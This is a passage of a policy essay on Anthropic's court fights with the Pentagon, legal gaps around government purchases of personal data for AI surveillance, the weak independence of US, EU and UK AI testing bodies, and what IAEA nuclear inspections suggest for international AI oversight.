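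On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

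Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that within hours OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him, "I think we are very close here."

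### The California ruling

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It brought two cases because the Pentagon had invoked two statutes. One went before Judge Lin in California and the other to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin suspended the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Anthropic mainly claimed that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. It had to show that the law protected what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even if Anthropic had not spoken.

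Its own documents made that difficult. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No one at the Pentagon had called the two exceptions a security risk in the two years they had been in force. Michael also feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it.

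Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers. Congress passed the statute in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from hostile suppliers, and it does not let a defence secretary order a general boycott.

But the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk also emphasised. If the Pentagon had quietly ended the contract and bought a different model, Anthropic would have had much less to sue over. The ruling therefore protects companies that criticise the government's plans for AI but does not stop the government from carrying out those plans.

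### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would work as needed. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas.

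The two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive as well as the law:

| | California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose a risk, under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, the Pentagon gave it one afterwards |
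| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban, the boycott and one designation | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. The first applies to an "adversary", and it is hard to call a company that for openly refusing a contract term. The second applies to "any person", which plainly includes a company, but it also requires a risk that the person will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think this covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). "Otherwise manipulate" is broad enough to give the majority some support, but Henderson's reading fits a law about sabotage better.

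The incidents that Katsas relied on also look less serious in Lin's account. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation.

Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed against Lin's March injunction, and the appeals court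 in California put that case on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. That case was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). Lin's August order was still in force after the September ruling.

The courts did limit the government's punishment of Anthropic. Lin stopped the broadest measures within 17 days of the lawsuit, before they could cost Anthropic the billions in revenue it feared losing. But the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". After the court ruled in September, lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, so the Pentagon may get some of the effect of Hegseth's boycott without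 ordering one.

The ruling gives other companies reason to worry too. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The ruling could also discourage companies from building AI that follows the law. On the majority's reasoning, a company that trained robot soldiers to refuse illegal orders might count as a risk, because the military could not be sure that the robots would do as it asked.

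Congress could settle the matter. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) noted that by late July, a defence bill for the coming year included a ban on designating American companies for declining contract terms. Even with such a ban, the Pentagon could still take its business elsewhere if a company refused its terms.

### Should a contractor decide military policy?

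The government's best argument is that the president, who is elected and commands the armed forces, has more legitimacy than the head of Anthropic to decide how the military uses AI. A company that makes missiles does not choose their targets, and it is not obvious why a company that makes AI should control how the military uses its product.

If every AI supplier could set conditions, military policy would depend partly on which company happened to have the best model. People who like Anthropic's conditions might strongly object to another company's. For example, a supplier could refuse to let the military use its model to defend a country whose government the supplier's chief executive disliked.

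The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. AFPI's Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the company cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Government lawyers also told Lin that the Pentagon has to trust its AI suppliers, because models are so "enormous and opaque" that it cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. In the Washington case, Judge Neomi Rao likewise called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Opacity would be a better reason for excluding Anthropic if its competitors' models were easier to inspect, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no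 riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

Thayer's argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else when it cannot agree on terms, but no reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The argument also depends heavily on the word "lawful". Government lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and a contract that allows every lawful use protects citizens only as well as the law does.

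### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

American law protects citizens poorly against a government that buys their data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. But phone apps also collect location data, and companies called data brokers trade in this and other personal information. Agencies have bought location data without a warrant, reasoning that *Carpenter* applies only when they compel a company to hand it over. A 1986 statute leaves a similar gap, because it restricts when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government but does not cover brokers who obtain those records and resell them.

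In the past, agencies often collected more than they could use. The journalist James Ball reported on mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that the agency struggled to give Congress examples of success and could point only to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

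Part of the difficulty is connecting records to people, which takes surprisingly little information. Suppose a broker sells the movements of a million phones without their owners' names. An agency wants to find a woman who lives on a street where one in 2,000 of the phones spends the night, and who works in a building where one in 1,000 spends the day. If where people live and where they work are unrelated, the expected number of other phones that match both is:

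1,000,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.5

There is then about a 61% chance that hers is the only phone that matches. If the agency also knows that she goes to a gym where one in 100 of the phones appears, the chance rises to over 99%.

Ordinary software can do this. A language model can also read the woman's posts, work out who her friends are and summarise what they seem to be planning, and it can do the same for everyone else in the data. Ball also imagines the FBI running hundreds of fake AI personas that join protesters' private chat groups. The scenario is hypothetical, but Ball argues that the technology for it already exists and that a government could at least try to defend it in court as legal.

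This is why it mattered whether Anthropic accepted a contract allowing Claude's use for "all lawful purposes". If an agency may lawfully buy Americans' data in bulk, that contract would probably let it analyse the data with Claude, whereas Anthropic's exception for mass surveillance could forbid it.

Neither Lin nor the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether such analysis is lawful, and other courts may rarely get the chance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. People whose location data an agency has bought usually won't know about the purchase either. Anthropic, by contrast, could sue because Trump and Hegseth had announced its punishment on social media.

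In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it before that Congress ended. This legal gap was still open in the summer of 2026, when Amodei called for closing it and Ball described federal agencies' bulk purchases as entirely legal.

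Legislators could also strengthen the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs the records that federal agencies keep on individuals. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the Act needs wider coverage and independent oversight. The need for independent oversight has become more pressing since Trump dismissed three members of the federal privacy oversight board in January 2025.

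### Exemptions for national security

European countries have more general laws on data and AI, but these often exempt intelligence agencies. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), the campaign group Privacy International concluded that British intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that their tools can probably judge people's sentiments, map their relationships and predict their movements. It also found that British governments keep exempting the agencies from many rules even when they regulate AI.

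The group had to piece this together from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' vague public statements. In 2024, for instance, the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said their agencies used AI for everything from "summarisation to ideation". Such evidence shows that the agencies use AI widely, but not how often they use it on ordinary citizens.

British agencies face some legal limits. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant for intercepting communications in bulk also needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. But Parliament wrote the act before modern language models existed, when an agency that held millions of messages still needed people to read them. A judge who approves bulk collection today is in effect approving far more analysis than in 2016.

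The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a government agency or a private company. If the police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies. So it strictly limits how police may use live facial recognition in public places, but does not limit an intelligence agency that uses the same cameras only to protect national security.

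The legal reason for this is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The danger is that a government can call a protest movement a national security threat and give the work to its intelligence agency instead of its police.

Other laws still apply to those agencies, including the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had to authorise it. But the court accepted bulk interception in principle. The case began only after Snowden's leaks in 2013, and by the time it ended eight years later, Parliament had already replaced the system.

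### When a competitor accepts the terms

Anthropic's two exceptions were a weak restraint even before the Pentagon objected to them. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The military version of Claude included a tool that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The contract would have restrained officials who took it seriously, but an agency that ignored it would probably have faced no consequences. Restrictions trained into a model are harder to ignore, but the D.C. Circuit treated such restrictions as a security risk.

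The larger problem is that the government can go to another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors", none of which had raised the same concerns. If four companies have good enough models and each is 50% likely to refuse, independently of the others, the chance that all four refuse is only about 6%. In reality companies watch one another, and Anthropic's treatment gives the others a reason to agree. Even if every company refused, the Pentagon could run an open-weight model without asking anyone.

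A competitor's deal may include its own safeguards. OpenAI's reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff. He was criticising a rival hours after losing the Pentagon's business, so his opinion alone doesn't establish how good the safety layer was.

Anthropic's refusal still made public a demand that the Pentagon had been pressing in private, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Anthropic's support. A company with a much better model than its competitors also has some bargaining power. In April, while the government was fighting Anthropic in court, the NSA began using the company's new model, Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cited. But a lead over competitors may last only months, and a company that wants to keep government customers will be under pressure to give way.

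A statute limiting what agencies may do with AI would apply no matter which model they bought. But whoever enforced it would need access to the agencies' systems, including the secret ones.

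## Can an oversight body inside government stay independent?

An oversight body inside government can have legal powers and security clearances that outsiders rarely get, but its head works for people the body may need to contradict. The US Federal Reserve has so far kept its independence under a president who wanted to remove one of its governors. Most of the other American bodies whose independence he has tested have not kept theirs. CAISI, which tests frontier models for the US government, had little legal independence to begin with.

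### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created CAISSI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It became CAISSI in 2026 because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

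The work changed less than the names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office's job as testing models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models. CAISSI is also the AI industry's main contact in government, and is supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It is awkward for one office to test companies' models and also defend those companies against foreign regulators.

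CAISI had better access to models than its mandate might suggest. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also covered testing after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024 and had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Together, the agreements gave a small office early access to models from five leading companies, but only for as long as the companies agreed.

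CAISSI lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job in April after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed Burns's departure on the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then suing the government. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISSI's acting director.

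### The June executive order

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. On 21 May he had refused to sign an earlier version, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the company releases it to other trusted partners, down from up to 90 in the rejected draft, according to a lobbying firm's analysis, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

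The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the main decisions to agencies other than the Commerce Department. The director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security design the scheme. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, and BGR found that the May draft did not require them to do so.

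The NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone, so there is a good case for letting it decide which frontier models the government should see early. But it also conducts surveillance and uses frontier models itself. An agency that wants the most capable models for its own work is a poor choice to make that decision, at least without someone else checking.

Semafor reported that officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline and invited companies to a briefing. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies that missed the briefing could not know what they would be volunteering for, and the public could not judge whether the tests were any good.

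### The halt to public reports

CAISI's public reports on models became scarce at about the same time. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the centre would probably continue its internal evaluations but might no longer be able to share the findings. In August, Khanna asked Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

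It is unclear who benefited from that silence. Findings against Chinese models suited the administration's policy, and Budd (2026), a Republican senator, had praised the centre's research in June. The administration may have wanted to control all publications on AI, or the centre may have had too few staff and no leader to approve its reports. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, but a legal duty to publish by a fixed date would have made it easier to tell.

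The halt was also less complete than news reports suggested. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISSI's draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. Such guidance is useful to other testers, but the public can't learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

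### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News described the arrangement as a request to report informally.

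Some people think this could help CAISI by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, its whole budget would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing power. According to FedScoop, Kratsios himself told a House hearing that testing requires resources because the experts can easily earn more in the private sector. A warning from CAISI is also more likely to matter if someone close to the president reads it.

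Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

This fear has a precedent. In 2004 Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, and placed it inside the White House. Administration officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first report to Congress, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007. Congress then moved the board out of the White House.

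On a rough scale from 0 (no protection) to 2 (strong protection), CAISSI scores two points out of ten:

| Question | CAISSI in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes its leaders? | The administration, with no protected term | 0 |
| Who pays for it? | Congress, but very little | 1 |
| Who grants it access? | Companies, under voluntary agreements | 1 |
| Who may publish its findings? | The administration decides | 0 |
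| Who can enforce a finding? | Other parts of government, if they choose | 0 |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has sponsored a bill to write the centre into law, which would make it harder to abolish. Protecting its director from dismissal has been much more difficult since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026.

### How American overseers lost their removal protection

The American Constitution says how to appoint senior officials but, apart from impeachment, not how to remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it allowed an important exception.

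President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt because it regarded the FTC's work as closer to making laws and judging cases than to carrying out the president's policies. Congress later gave similar protection to the leaders of dozens of agencies.

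In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it enforces the law against private parties, and that officials who use this power must answer to the president. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

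Roberts makes a constitutional version of the legitimacy argument for government oversight. If power is used badly, he wrote, the people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". But if an oversight body finds that the president is abusing his power, he can dismiss its members before voters hear about it.

The ruling left some protections against removal in place and others undecided. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to uphold protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It relied on the history of the early national banks, which ran with little presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists questions that remain open, including the status of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, and "inferior officers", who work under an agency's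 head. The critical essay *A President Unbound* argues that the Court also in effect overruled *Morrison v. Olson*, the main modern precedent for protecting inferior officers.

The most important passage for independent AI oversight is a brief one about bodies that only investigate and inform. The Court noted that this work may count as helping Congress to legislate, in which case it might not be executive power. An AI regulator that could fine companies or block their models would almost certainly use executive power, so the president could dismiss its leaders at will. A body that only tested models and published the results would have a better chance of keeping its leaders protected from such dismissal.

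Congress already has an office of this kind, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. It belongs to the legislative branch, and its head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. A similar office for AI could test models and report to Congress. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so the office could not block a dangerous model itself. In the United States, then, an overseer can probably have strong protection from removal or the power to enforce its findings, but not both. If so, a body with the power to impose even short halts on AI development would need leaders whom the president could dismiss.

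The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could restrain presidents in other ways, such as by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before an agency can act. These rules would hinder a president who wanted to use an agency against his enemies. They would not hinder one who wanted it to do nothing, and might even help him. Within days of the ruling Trump had removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, the subject of Blacksberg (2026), in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*

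### The privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows how a quorum rule can help a president. It is supposed to have five members from both parties, who serve six-year terms. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, a White House official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They did not, and were soon told they had been dismissed, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025).

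The board's chair was already due to leave, so only one Republican remained. The Record explained that without a quorum, the board could not start or finish projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved. Losing its quorum limited the board's work without anyone having to abolish it or forbid it to investigate.

In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the board to take both members back. Six weeks later an appeals court suspended that order. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) noted that nothing in the board's statute restricted the president's power to dismiss its members. When Congress moved the board out of the White House in 2007, it deleted a clause saying that members served at the president's pleasure but did not list any grounds for dismissal. The judges also held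 that the loss of the quorum did not justify reinstating anyone.

The appeals court then put the case on hold to wait for the decision in *Slaughter*, according to Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In November 2026, almost two years after the dismissals, James was still urging a court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

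LeBlanc and Felten have one argument that Slaughter lacked. The board advises the president and Congress and does not enforce the law against anyone, so its work resembles the investigating and informing that the Supreme Court set aside. But even if a court agrees, they still have to show that the statute protects them from removal, which Congress could have stated explicitly but did not.

### "Complete independence" in Europe

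European data protection authorities have much stronger legal protection, because the Court of Justice has enforced their "complete independence" against three governments. A 2010 ruling required Germany to end regional governments' power to overrule the authorities that oversaw companies.

Austria's authority already took no instructions, but it was tied to the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), the court objected to three of those ties:

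- The member who ran the authority's daily business was a federal official, with a superior in government who could influence his or her career.
- The authority's staff worked for the Chancellery, which the authority also had to oversee.
- The chancellor had an unconditional right to be told about all aspects of the authority's work.

The court allowed a ministry's budget to include the authority's money and staff, as long as this did not compromise the authority's independence.

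Hungary removed its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, by reorganising the office. He had begun a six-year term in 2008, but at the end of 2011 Hungary abolished his post, created a new authority and appointed someone else to lead it. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the court held that a country may redesign its authority but must normally let the current head finish the term. Otherwise, fear of early dismissal could lead to the "prior compliance" that had worried the court in the German case.

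The judgment went in Jóri's favour, but he did not return to office. It came more than two years after he had lost his post and less than six months before his term would have ended. A government willing to lose in court can therefore still get the official it wants for most of a term.

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, wrote much of this into law. Members of an authority serve for at least four years, and governments can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The authorities choose their own staff and have separate public budgets. CAISSI would meet almost none of these requirements. White House officials who receive informal reports from its staff have much the same advantage as the Austrian chancellor had.

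### The EU AI Office and the UK institute

The EU did not apply the same standard to its own AI overseer. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital policy department. It has no separate legal identity, and its head has no protected term. The AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but the Commission itself enforces the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, through the AI Office.

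The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which gives it some independence from national governments because the EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from them. But it is not independent of the Commission itself, which also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States. If the United States threatened tariffs over a fine on an American company, the same institution would be deciding on the fine and negotiating over the tariffs.

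The AI Office has far more power than CAISSI. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict or recall it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to dangerous models. This makes it harder for officials to claim they were not warned, but the panel cannot make the Commission act.

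The UK AI Security Institute depends on its ministry more completely. No statute protects its director, its budget or its right to publish, and it tests companies' models by agreement. In February 2025, without needing Parliament's approval, ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute is much better funded than CAISSI and has published a good deal of research, but both reflect the policy of British governments so far, and a minister could legally stop the reports.

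### What central banks show

Central banks provide more evidence about formal independence than AI overseers can, because most countries have had a central bank for decades. In 1992 the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published a study of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They scored central bank laws on 16 features, such as the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and the limits on lending to the government. They also measured how often each bank changed its governor.

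Rich countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence did not predict inflation, but inflation tended to be higher where central bank governors changed more often. In Argentina, for example, the law gave governors four-year terms, but they lasted about one year on average because by custom they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed.

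The economists suggested that a central bank was probably dependent on the government if it changed governors more often than about every four or five years, because governors were then changing more often than governments. CAISSI's loss of two directors between April and July 2026 is not a good sign, although four months is far too short a period to compare with 40 years.

A 2008 study of 137 countries by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan found that high inflation made central bank governors more likely to lose their jobs. Some may have lost them because they did badly, so turnover is not always a sign of political interference.

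Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues found that laws on central bank independence reduced inflation most clearly in countries with moderate limits on what rulers could do. Rulers under weak limits could ignore the law, while countries with strong limits had less room for improvement. This agrees fairly well with Hanretty and Koop's finding that the rule of law matters more than a regulator's statute. The result also suggests that a strong charter for an AI overseer would help most in countries where the government respects its courts only some of the time.

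### Which protections held

The same protection often failed in one place and held in another:

| Protection | Failed | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with no stated grounds for dismissal | Privacy board | |
| Stated grounds for dismissal | FTC | Federal Reserve |
| Notice before dismissal | Inspectors general | Federal Reserve |
| Court order to stay in office during the case | FTC, privacy board | Federal Reserve, Copyright Office |
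| Court ruling that the head must finish the term | Hungary | |

In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. A judge ruled in September 2025 that this was illegal but refused to reinstate them, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. Under this ruling, the notice requirement does little to restrain a president who is willing to ignore it.

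Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, did much better. Trump announced her dismissal on 25 August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Fifteen days later a judge ordered that she could stay in her post while she contested the dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court left that order in place because Trump had not given her notice and a chance to answer. The courts had not yet decided whether the allegations justified removing her.

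Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, has also kept her post for now. Trump dismissed her in May 2025, the day after her office said in a report that copyright law may not allow some of the ways companies train AI. The Supreme Court let her stay in office during her lawsuit without ruling on the merits. Her office is part of the Library of Congress, which may help her, though the parties dispute how far the president controls the Library.

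Cook and Perlmutter stayed because judges acted before their replacements could settle in. Jóri got no such early ruling. Judges ruled for LeBlanc, Felten and Slaughter, but higher courts overruled them within months. A law creating an AI overseer could therefore keep its head in office until a court has approved the dismissal, and require its test results to be published after a fixed time unless a judge agrees to keep them secret. After *Slaughter*, the US Congress could probably give the first protection only to a body that cannot enforce its findings. The publication rule would not depend on who led the body, so it might survive even if the president replaced everyone in charge.

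## What nuclear oversight shows

The idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, is appealing partly because no single president could dismiss an overseer that answered to many governments. The IAEA has publicly contradicted even its largest government funder. But it cannot inspect sites in a country that refuses it entry, and its inspections exist to reassure other governments, so they do little for people endangered by their own government.

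### Who runs the IAEA

The IAEA began work in 1957 to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they do not turn it into weapons. Under these checks, known as safeguards, countries keep records of their nuclear material and inspectors test whether the records are right. Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which requires most of its members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five members exempt from this requirement are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which may keep nuclear weapons and decide for themselves which sites to open to inspectors.

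A 35-member Board of Governors controls the IAEA. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing Board gives some seats to the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. Each governor represents a government and has one vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so no country has a veto. The Board appoints the director general for four years, with the approval of the full membership.

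Member states share the cost on a scale modelled on the UN's, under which richer countries pay more. The United States pays about a quarter. A country that falls two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote, but that penalty is small compared with the harm a large contributor could do to the agency by withholding its money.

The Statute forbids the staff, from the director general down to the guards, to take instructions from any government, and every member promises not to try to influence them. This protects the inspectors' findings better than it protects what happens next, because governments control most of the other steps:

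| Step | How a state can block it |
|---|---|
| A state accepts safeguards | It can stay out of the NPT, as India, Israel and Pakistan have, or leave |
| Inspectors visit | It can refuse entry or reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 |
| Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who must tell the Board | It can withhold the information they need |
| The Board finds the state in non-compliance and reports it to the UN Security Council | A majority of governors can vote no or wait |
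| The Security Council orders the state to comply or imposes sanctions | Any of the five permanent members can veto this |

The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical help, ask for nuclear material back and suspend a country's membership privileges.

### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors later visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne (1992) recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the areas they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was secretly working on a bomb in some of the neighbouring buildings. Inspectors at the time mostly checked the material a country had declared, so Iraq in effect chose what they saw. According to the IAEA, governments that strongly suspected Iraq did not share their suspicions.

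The programme came to light only after Iraq lost a war in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors. Aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. Guards kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The inspectors arrived at the next camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two of the team climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. In July Iraq admitted to almost 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

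The inspectors succeeded because they had the Security Council's backing and intelligence from governments, neither of which the agency can supply for itself. Such intelligence can also be wrong. In March 2003 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States had cited the uranium story as evidence against Iraq, and invaded within two weeks. In 2005 it tried to deny ElBaradei a third term, but gave up when other governments would not support the attempt. A similar effort had removed the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate three years earlier, so luck as well as the rules helped ElBaradei keep his post.

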